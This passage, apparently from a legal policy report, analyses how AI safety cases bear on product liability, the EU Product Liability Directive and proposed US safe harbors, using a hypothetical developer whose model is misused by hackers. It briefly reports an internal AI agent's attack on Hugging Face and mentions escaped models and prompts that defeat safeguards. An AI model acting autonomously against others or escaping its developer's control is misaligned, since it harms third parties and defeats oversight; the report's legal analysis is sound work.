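California is friendlier to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A thin safety record would then weaken Marlow's defense, although in most states it would weaken the man's claim.

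Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can also win by the older *consumer expectations* test, which treats a design as defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test suits simple failures, such as a homework assistant that gives a child instructions for mixing a poisonous gas, but it fits the blackout poorly. The Supreme Court of California held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only where everyday experience is enough to judge the design, and few people have firm expectations about how well a language model resists hackers.

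Technical evidence from a safety case has little effect under a test based on the level of safety that people may expect, but public statements can have more. If a developer publishes a summary claiming that its model reliably refuses to help with attacks, the summary raises that level, even if the full safety case contains pages of caveats.

### Known hazards, stated scope and the duty to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. The plaintiff generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and failed to warn of it adequately, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

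In a product liability claim, a safety case helps prove that a developer knew of a danger, much as it helps prove foreseeability in a negligence suit. The "defeaters" in the template by Goemans and colleagues are especially useful to a plaintiff. If Marlow's engineers had recorded that tools might make their test scores misleadingly low, Marlow could hardly argue that the danger was unknowable.

Proving that a warning would have helped is harder. A warning would not have deterred the gang, so the ventilator patient would have to identify someone else who would have acted on one, perhaps a cloud company that hosted the model and could have restricted its tools. Warning claims fit better where a developer's customer uses the model in good faith and something goes wrong.

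In those cases the scope of the safety case may matter most. Suppose Marlow's safety case covers the model only without tools, while its sales staff encourage customers to connect the model to their email and payment systems. A customer who loses data that way can quote the scope statement to show that Marlow knew its safety evidence didn't cover this use and didn't tell customers.

The scope of a safety case can also expire, which gives Marlow reason to reconsider its warnings. Many states require sellers to warn customers about serious dangers discovered after the sale, if the sellers can identify and reach those customers. A frontier developer whose customers log in to an account can identify and reach them more easily than a ladder company can.

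A clearly published scope also helps the developer, because a customer who ignored it will find it harder to blame the model. But makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and under the American Law Institute's approach, a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if a reasonable alternative was available.

### American proposals to treat AI as a product

Safety records won't help a plaintiff's product liability claim if the court decides that an AI model is a service rather than a product. Plaintiffs suing chatbot makers have pleaded design defects, but whether AI models in general count as products remains an open question.

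Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to settle whether AI systems are products by declaring that they are, and thought a definite federal answer might prompt the states to follow. Arnold favored product liability because it directs courts to the level of safety that is technically feasible, weighs risks directly against benefits, and applies to companies all along the supply chain. Arnold also reported an argument that product liability limits the temptation to "go through the motions" of safety procedures without reducing risk.

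That last argument is the best reason to prefer product liability to SB 1047's four factors. A court applying a pure product test would give a developer no credit for a well-kept protocol if the model was dangerous. Arnold conceded that product liability is poorly suited to defects that emerge after release or after someone alters the system. The statement therefore also recommended duties to test for dangerous and unexpected capabilities, which would generate much of the evidence that plaintiffs need. It mentioned a safe harbor only in connection with stolen and openly released models.

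Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, so that injured people would not have to wait for each state's courts. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. These claims are familiar from state law, and a safety record would serve much the same purpose in them.

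The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further in a model bill for state legislatures that it published in July 2026. As drafted by Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, it would make frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Courts would keep the ordinary defect tests but would also have to consider three further matters:

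- whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm;
- whether the developer maintained reasonable safety and security protocols, including documented risk assessments, protection against theft, and monitoring after release;
- whether its testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence.

The bill lists usage monitoring among the things a court must consider, which would answer Marlow's argument that monitoring is a service. It also covers records of "any decisions to release notwithstanding identified risks", a description that closely matches the Marlow managers' decision.

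Much of this list concerns the developer's conduct. Two of the three items resemble SB 1047's factors, so a developer with excellent protocols could cite them in its defense even if its model did harm. The bill limits that argument, because compliance with regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat liability. A developer that matched the state of the art could still lose if it fell short of the listed practices.

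The bill would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce relevant records, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. The bill would also apply to harm from models released before it took effect, whose developers may never have kept the required records, and it doesn't say whether a court should excuse them. Six years may be too short for a model that stays in service for a long time, because the period runs from release. SB 1047's five-year period ran from the end of public availability.

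Developers object to such proposals mainly over who pays. In comments to NTIA, Anthropic warned that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI". Salesforce, a business software company, argued that the customer decides how to use a general tool and knows more about the risk in its own setting. The model bill also makes distributors and customers liable if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. But each liable party could owe the injured person the full amount, and the developer could not use contracts to make its customers cover its share. The company with the most money, often the developer, might well pay first and then have to pursue the others for their shares.

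### Europe's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed two liability directives in September 2022, one on claims based on fault and one on defective products. A directive sets goals that EU member states' national laws must achieve. Only the product directive became law.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) set out the fault proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier in two steps. The first was a court order to disclose evidence, backed by a presumption of breach if the company refused. According to a European Parliament summary, the claimant needed enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the order could cover only necessary and proportionate evidence, which ruled out general searches of a company's files.

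The second step dealt with causation. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explains that a victim would have to show that someone had broken a relevant obligation and that a causal link with the AI's performance was "reasonably likely". The court could then presume that the breach had caused the damage. The defendant could rebut this presumption, for instance by proving a different cause. One of the Commission's examples was a drone operator who ignored the instructions for use. In such a case, the developer's stated scope of safe use would help prove the operator's fault and might protect the developer.

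The proposal was a poor fit for frontier models. Its disclosure rule covered high-risk systems. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act defines this category mainly by use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, so a claimant injured through a general chatbot might have been unable to use the rule. Commission staff updated the proposal in 2024 to match the final AI Act, but the Commission withdrew it the following year.

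*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

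### A claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It also treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

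If the blackout happens in Europe, the ventilator patient first has to check that the directive covers his loss. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The power company can't claim because it is not an individual, and neither can anyone whose loss is purely financial. The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. An older model stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

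He then has to prove a defect, meaning that the model lacked the safety that the public was entitled to expect or that the law required. He can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. As under the withdrawn proposal, he must present facts that make his claim plausible, and the court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. The order could cover Marlow's safety case, its test results and the managers' estimate. European courts have traditionally allowed much less disclosure than American ones, so for many claimants the disclosure rule is the directive's most important change.

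Under the European rule, if Marlow withholds evidence that it should disclose, the court presumes that the model was defective. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a court *may* draw an inference on the particular points the missing records relate to. But the European rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that never investigated a danger has nothing to withhold.

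According to a guide by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, and a causal link when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

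A breach of mandatory safety rules also creates a presumption of defect if those rules exist to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, its term for large-scale dangers from such models. Whether that duty counts as a product safety rule for this purpose will probably be disputed, and no court has settled it. A developer does not breach a mandatory rule merely by breaking a promise in its own safety case, though the promise may still show what safety people were entitled to expect.

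Marlow can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also use the *development risk defense*, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Marlow's own knowledge doesn't decide whether the defense applies, but a safety case that names the hazard leaves almost no room for it, because it shows that someone could discover the hazard. Knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also counts, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers can't rely indefinitely on what was known at launch.

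### Secrets, security and the cost of disclosure

A frontier developer has good reasons to resist handing over a complete safety record. The record may contain training methods that are valuable to competitors and material that would help attackers, such as prompts that defeat the safeguards or detailed tests of biological weapons knowledge. The directive requires courts to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and judges have long experience of doing this for recipes and customer lists. If a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards leaks from a court file, the developer may be able to fix the model, but nobody can recall existing copies if the weights are already public.

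Disclosure also costs money. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to locate their design, testing and security records now, because a court may order them to organize evidence into an understandable form. It adds that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. Denmark's draft law would let courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft would not allow this, and it would also rule out fines as a way to enforce disclosure orders.

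Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation is worth its cost. They write that strict rules on documentation and outside validation have helped innovation in aviation software by reducing uncertainty about liability. They offer little evidence for that effect, and aviation developers work to settled technical standards that frontier AI lacks. The argument is most convincing for a developer that would keep good records anyway, since a well-organized safety case is cheaper to disclose than years of scattered messages.

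### Which countries are ready

The member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. At least four of the 27 had done so by early December. Hungary was first, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), and the government published it on October 27. Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

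| Latest reported stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The table's entries, except those for Germany and Austria, come from Reed Smith's summer 2026 survey, and some may now be out of date. Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the fall.

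If a country is late to implement the directive, claimants there must rely on existing national law, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws will still differ after every country has acted. Finland's draft excludes the development risk defense, while Covington lists nine countries that keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Under Finland's draft, Marlow could be held liable even for a defect that no scientist could have found.

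### The Safety and Security Model Report

European claimants may soon ask for a developer's Safety and Security Model Report. These reports come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a report for each model that poses systemic risk. They also promise to submit it around the time of release to the EU's AI Office, which regulates such models under the Act.

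The report describes the model, how the developer trained it and how people are likely to use it. In the report, the developer must also justify the decision to release the model by explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable, what safety margins it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would stop holding. The report then sets out the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and their limitations, and any reports from outside evaluators. If the developer later has reason to think the justification no longer holds, it must update the report.

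This is much closer to a safety case than anything SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, because it contains an argument that the model is safe enough. A claimant can read the conditions under which the justification would fail as a statement of scope, and the limitations of the safeguards as a list of known hazards. The code doesn't require a list of rejected safeguards, so an American plaintiff would still need internal messages to find an alternative design.

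Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office has the full report but must keep business secrets confidential, so an injured person's request to the regulator would probably fail. A claimant would do better to ask a court to order disclosure from the developer under the new directive. Because many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, a claimant could also use a US federal statute that lets courts order companies in their district to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit. An American plaintiff could request the European report in ordinary discovery, since the developer has a copy.

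The report would not decide the case. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) stresses that the code is voluntary and does not bind courts. A judge could find a model defective even if the AI Office had not objected to its report, and a developer that departed from the code would not automatically be liable.

Some dangerous models also have no report. Developers write reports for models they put on the European market, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers models they use only internally. LawAI notes that the main model in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI system that the company did not intend to release. The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market. Someone injured by an escaped internal model would probably have to bring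 an ordinary negligence claim under national law, without the help that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to provide.

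## Safety documents as the condition for legal protection

Several proposals would change tort law to protect a developer from lawsuits if it had first shown, or at least documented, that its system was safe. Early drafts of SB 1047 included a similar "limited duty exemption", but it applied only to the bill's own duties, not to tort law. Some of the tort proposals would make developers strictly liable by default but apply ordinary negligence to those with a good safety case. Others would keep negligence as the default and let a certificate or a published document excuse even a careless developer.

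### A way out of strict liability

In the November 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Arnold suggested that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of model weights that thieves had copied or the developer had published. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once the weights are out, the developer can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards. A rule for stolen weights alone might have backfired, because a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights before anyone stole them.

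Arnold also acknowledged that such a rule has drawbacks, because open release is a major source of innovation and even scrupulous security sometimes fails. Arnold therefore suggested that Congress could let developers apply for a safe harbor, or limit strict liability to the largest companies. The statement doesn't specify what an applicant would have to show, who would judge the application or how a developer could lose the protection. A safety case about the security of the weights would be a natural thing to submit, but Arnold didn't propose one.

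*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) did eventually propose one, but only in a much longer revision in March 2025. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, first posted the essay in November 2023. That version and the text dated February 2024 relied on hard caps on the computation used to train and run a model. The passage on safety cases and liability therefore belongs to the debate of 2025 and is not evidence of what people were proposing in 2023.

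The revision keeps the caps and adds a liability regime. Building or running a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Everyone responsible for the system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, and a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

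A developer could return to ordinary negligence by showing that its system met one of five descriptions:

- it uses little computation, at least ten times less than the caps allow (so at most $10^{26}$ operations in training);
- it is *weak*, meaning roughly below human experts at its intended tasks;
- it is *narrow*, with a fixed and limited set of tasks;
- it is *passive*, with very little ability to act without direct human involvement;
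- it is safe, secure and controllable, as shown by a proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

Credible estimates of computation would be enough for the first. For the others, the developer would write a safety case, and a government agency or an auditor it has credentialed would have to approve it.

Frontier developers could not use most of these routes. Their current models match experts at many tasks, work across many fields and act for long periods without supervision, so they are not weak, narrow or passive. Only the last route is left, and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. In practice, the scheme would make these companies strictly liable. Aguirre hopes for this result because companies might then delay building such systems until they could control them.

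The protection is modest. A victim could still sue a developer with an approved safety case and win by proving carelessness, and could use the safety case as evidence. Aguirre doesn't explain how a developer would lose the safe harbor. For example, a developer might give a model the tools to run a company's payroll after an agency has accepted that the model is passive. The protection could end where the safety case's stated scope ends, but legislators would have to write that rule into the law.

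NTIA considered safe harbors in March 2024 and endorsed none. Only a small minority of commenters discussed them. Some doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harm their systems cause. Others wanted one for researchers, and perhaps auditors, who test systems in good faith. That protection would stop a company from suing someone who broke its safeguards in order to report a flaw, and it would not limit victims' ability to sue. NTIA noted that the national cybersecurity strategy recommended safe harbors alongside new liability rules for software, and it asked for a thorough study that would include the people AI systems affect. It also warned that audits and similar checks do not replace liability rules.

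### Ball's private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) takes negligence as the baseline and proposes less liability than that for certified developers. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its own technical standards for safety and security, and developers could choose a certifier or stay out of the system. A developer that joined would undergo an annual audit. In exchange, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its models.

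Ball compares AI to other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. An electric utility may be liable when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the current. Legislatures and regulators deal with those misuses instead. Intelligence is even more general than electricity, so Ball doubts that courts could say which misuses of it were unforeseeable. He imagines humans without higher reasoning, one of whom finds a spring whose water gives full intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the finder were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

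The comparison is weakest where a developer has the most control. Frontier developers monitor customers for abuse and train their models to refuse some requests, whereas a phone company doesn't listen to calls and block the fraudulent ones. Ball lists monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also acknowledges that phone companies and utilities are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America. Unlike a developer under his scheme, they can't opt out of regulation.

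Ball's practical objections to lawsuits are harder to dismiss. One is that victims tend to sue the richest company within reach. For example, a Chinese startup built the AI agent Manus partly on a model from the American developer Anthropic. When Manus launched, Anthropic would have been the easiest company for an injured American to sue, however small its part in the harm. Another objection is that victims receive roughly half the money that defendants pay in tort cases, according to estimates Ball cites, while the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 percent. That program is an odd example for his purposes, though, because it pays people whose ability to sue is restricted by law. Ball's outline has no such fund, so a victim of misuse could sue only the criminal.

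The safe harbor wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI when its internal agents attacked Hugging Face. It also wouldn't block claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. A developer would lose protection in a particular case if it had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The certifier could withdraw protection if the developer failed to meet the standards. The commission could also revoke the certifier's license, which would immediately end protection for every company it had certified.

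Ball designed this collective penalty to stop a race to the bottom. If developers all chose the most lenient certifier, a disaster at one of them would expose the others to liability, so each has a reason to go elsewhere. But there are few frontier developers, and there might be only two or three certifiers. Revoking one license could strip protection from half the industry over one company's failure. A commission might well hesitate to do that, and certifiers would know it. Ball calls the penalty "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

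Ball's scheme would let each certifier decide whether to require a safety case, because he wants to see which methods work. One certifier might demand a complete argument that a model is safe enough, and another might check that the developer had run a list of tests. Ball also prefers to certify companies rather than individual models, since developers update models almost weekly. A court would learn less about the model that caused the damage from a company-wide certificate than from a safety case.

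### SB 813 and its retreat from immunity

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill along these lines, SB 813, in 2025. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 version, in which the state's Attorney General would have designated the certifiers. Fathom expected only a handful of organizations, including itself, to qualify.

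An applicant had to submit a plan for verifying that developers took "heightened care". The plan had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own or escape. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it. Designation lasted three years.

The protection went well beyond Ball's in one respect. If a model or application had a certificate at the time of the injury, there was an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, whether or not anyone had misused the system. Both the developer and businesses that used the model could rely on this defense, and only intentional misconduct defeated it. The committee imagined a company that puts certified self-driving software into its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover from the company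 or the developer. Revoking the certificate the next day would not have helped them, because it existed when the injury happened.

The author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Only developers could use the presumption, and "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption" would overcome it. This is much weaker protection than immunity. A plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so a presumption that such evidence can overcome gives the developer little extra protection. It would have protected developers more if the amendment had required especially strong proof to overcome it.

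Later versions of the bill dropped even this. By January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The summary of the June version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) includes no protection from liability. The commission was also gone when Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

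The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", expert auditors of AI systems. An auditor may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

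SB 1047 used almost the same words for its four factors. Over eighteen months, SB 813 went from offering near-immunity to offering a presumption, and then to treating an audit as evidence that a jury may weigh, which is about how California's existing law would have treated it. The final sentence also favors neither party. It makes the fact of an audit relevant whatever its result, so a plaintiff could use it to introduce an audit that went badly.

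### Protection in exchange for publication

Other bills require no certificate. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It concerns professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI in their work for clients. If an AI error harmed a client, the client could sue the professional but not the developer, provided the developer had met the bill's disclosure conditions.

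The developer must publish a model card and a specification of how it intends the model to behave, and must give professionals clear documentation of the model's limits and known failures. It may redact trade secrets only if they have no bearing on safety. It has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. Nobody checks the documents in advance, so a court would decide whether they were adequate once a developer claimed the protection. A developer would lose the protection for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

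Giving developers legal protection in exchange for safety documents makes sense when users can act on the documents. A surgeon who knows that a model misreads a certain kind of scan can look at the scan herself, so the document helps prevent the harm for which the developer gets protection. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a blackout caused by criminals, because the people who lose power never read the model card and couldn't have used it to protect themselves.

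Illinois considered a much broader shield in SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) summarizes the bill as protecting a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, after years of mostly defending itself against restrictive ones.

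Neither condition requires the developer to show that its model is safe. A developer could publish a poor protocol and still qualify. A negligent developer would also keep its protection, since only intentional or reckless conduct removes it. The protection covers the gravest harms and leaves smaller ones to ordinary law. This choice is hard to defend on safety grounds.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer with a substantially similar protocol could also satisfy the bill's publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Article 56 is the basis for the European code of practice, so a developer that chose the EU option would have to justify each release in a Safety and Security Model Report. This could have been more demanding than publishing the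 two documents, but developers could still choose to publish them instead.

SB 3444 stalled after it was sent back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record. Legislators made more progress with a different bill, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the audit duty would start in 2028 and that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue.

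| Proposal | What the developer must show | Who checks | What it gains | How it loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Relief from strict liability for misuse of stolen or published weights | Not specified |
| Aguirre, 2025 revision | The system is small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe | Agency or accredited auditor | Relief from strict liability; negligence claims continue | Not specified |
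| Ball, 2025 | The company meets a certifier's standards | Licensed private certifier, yearly | No tort claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or revocation |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The model has a certificate | Private certifier designated by the Attorney General | Defense to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct, or decertification before the injury |
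| SB 813, as enacted | An audit under a recognized standard | Auditor | Evidence only | Does not arise |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Published model card and specification, documentation for professionals | Nobody in advance | No claims over errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, late updates |
| SB 3444, 2026 | Published protocol and transparency report | Nobody in advance under the publication route | No liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless harm |

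### Two attacks and a $500 million threshold

Ball suggests that legislators who find a full safe harbor too generous could limit it to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, developers could have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection.

Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical developer, holds a certificate. The certifier's standard, like Marlow's own protocol, calls for testing models without access to hacking tools. One gang connects Marlow's model to such tools and destroys $300 million worth of transformers and factory equipment. Later, another gang does the same elsewhere and destroys $900 million worth. Marlow's files still contain the engineer's memo about such tools and the managers' decision to put off a safeguard.

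| Rule | $300 million attack | $900 million attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbor | Claim barred | Claim barred |
| Safe harbor below $500 million, presumption above | Claim barred | Owners must rebut the presumption |
| Safe harbor below $500 million, nothing above | Claim barred | Ordinary negligence suit |
| Presumption for every claim | Owners must rebut the presumption | Owners must rebut the presumption |
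| Evidence only | Jury weighs the certificate | Jury weighs the certificate |

With immunity, the owners of the equipment can win only if they prove that Marlow was at least grossly negligent. The memo might prove it, since the managers knew of the danger and chose to wait. But the owners don't have the memo, and if the judge dismisses the suit before discovery, they will never see it unless an employee leaks it. An exception for gross negligence does little for victims who can't get the evidence, but if the judge allows discovery, the developer loses much of the benefit of immunity.

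With a presumption, by contrast, the suit continues, so the owners get the memo in discovery and put it before the court. Under a weak presumption like the one in the amended SB 813, the memo alone would probably return the case to an ordinary negligence dispute. If the certificate is only evidence, the jury sees both documents from the start. Marlow's lawyers will say that an independent expert approved its testing, and the owners' lawyers will ask whether that expert saw the memo.

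The threshold also changes what Marlow does beforehand. Suppose a new safeguard costs 5 million dollars and reduces the chance of a major attack by one percentage point. Half of such attacks would do 300 million dollars of damage and half 900 million. The expected harm that the safeguard prevents is, in millions of dollars,

$$0.01 \times (0.5 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 900) = 6$$

so the safeguard is worth its cost. If Marlow would have to pay for any attack after skipping it, Marlow installs it. With a full safe harbor, Marlow saves nothing in damages by installing it. With protection below 500 million dollars and none above, the liability it avoids is

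$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 900 = 4.5$$

which is slightly too little to justify spending 5 million. At a cost of 4 million dollars, Marlow would install the safeguard, and customers would be safer from small attacks too, because the company can't know in advance how large an attack will be. A threshold therefore preserves much of the incentive that a full safe harbor removes, though not all of it.

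The 500 million dollar threshold also invites disputes over valuation, because victims get nothing from the developer if the damage is 499 million dollars but may get everything if it is 501 million. Ball concedes in a footnote that damages are difficult to estimate without litigation, which the scheme exists to avoid, and that a statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate them. The statute would also need to define an incident. If one gang uses the same stolen account for three attacks that each cause 300 million dollars of damage, the victims will argue that the attacks were a single 900 million dollar incident, and the developer will argue that they were three separate ones.

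### Objections to safe harbors

In their April comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) urged the experts advising California on frontier AI to warn against broad safe harbors. Arnold had suggested a safe harbor in 2023, but the two positions are consistent. The earlier proposal would have softened a new strict liability created by Congress, while the comments object to removing the "background tort law protections" that people already have.

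Weil and Arnold's main objection is that a safe harbor removes most of the reason to take any precaution the standard doesn't expressly require, such as Marlow's $5 million safeguard. They add that it would be historically unusual to grant so much legal protection in exchange for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. A developer that follows good practice can already tell a jury that it did. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, made the same point against SB 813.

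Ball answers that certifiers are supposed to demand more than ordinary care, so a developer that does only what its certifier requires might still be safer than one that guesses what a jury will want. Ball also argues that large customers, especially in regulated industries, would value the certificate, and that losing it could hurt a developer more than a fine would. These are good reasons to get and stay certified, but they don't give a developer a reason to exceed the standard, so the arrangement depends on how good the standard is.

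The committee that analyzed SB 813 doubted that competing certifiers would keep their standards high, because developers choose who certifies them and would favor the least demanding. It also thought the exception for intentional misconduct would give businesses that use certified models an incentive not to look for problems, since harm from a problem they didn't know about would not be intentional. Ball's exception for gross negligence weakens this incentive, because willful blindness can itself be grossly negligent.

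Protecting developers from liability also removes their reason to buy insurance. This matters because insurers, who pay if a developer's safeguards fail, have reason to inspect them. Requiring developers to buy insurance would not help much, because premiums would stop tracking the risk. Weil and Arnold therefore think insurance depends on liability and can't replace it.

A standard can also go out of date. Marlow's certifier tested models without tools, which may have been sensible when it wrote the standard. Weil and Arnold, like van der Merwe and colleagues, see an advantage in having courts decide after the harm has occurred. Ball thinks competing private bodies would update their standards faster than a government agency would, and that judges and juries are no better than an agency at writing them. Few cases reach trial, and they arrive in no useful order, so one unusual lawsuit could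 set the rule for the industry. The March 2025 version of SB 813 tried to address outdated standards by requiring certifiers to specify which model updates would need a new certificate, and by letting the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

Certification and liability are more evenly matched in how they respond to new dangers. A certifier can respond within weeks if it chooses to, while a lawsuit takes years. But liability affects developers before any court rules, because a company that expects to pay for harm has to keep looking for what its tests miss.

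The easiest objection to defend is that the conditions for protection require too little. Ball points out that some developers won't join a voluntary scheme if the protection is too weak or the conditions are too demanding. That supports offering developers a fair exchange, but it can't justify SB 3444, which would have given a developer immunity for its worst accidents if it published two documents.

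### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

American law already contains bargains of this kind, such as the one Ohio adopted for data breaches in 2018. A hacked business can defeat a tort claim that its poor security caused the breach if it proves that it maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program. The program must have reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Nobody certifies the program beforehand, and a court decides after the breach whether it was good enough.

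Ohio's legislators dealt with the problem of frozen practice by tying the defense to frameworks that other bodies revise. Businesses have a year to conform to each new version. The appropriate scale of a program depends on the business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. The objection about incentives still applies, because a business that conforms can skip an inexpensive extra precaution and keep its defense, even if a jury would have found the omission careless.

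The frameworks on Ohio's list came out of long experience with ordinary computer security, and many consultants can tell a business whether it conforms to them. Frontier AI has no frameworks as settled as these. The stakes also differ, because the Ohio defense concerns breaches of personal information, not deaths or ruined power stations.

No published study appears to have measured whether the Ohio defense reduced breaches, raised spending on security or left more victims without compensation. Few reported court decisions seem to apply it. Several other states have since adopted the idea in some form, which shows support among legislators but isn't evidence that the defense made anyone safer.

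### Riegel and the price of strong protection

Federally approved medical devices have much stronger protection. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery above the pressure limit on its label, which also advised against using it for his type of blockage. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, manufacture and labeling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1.

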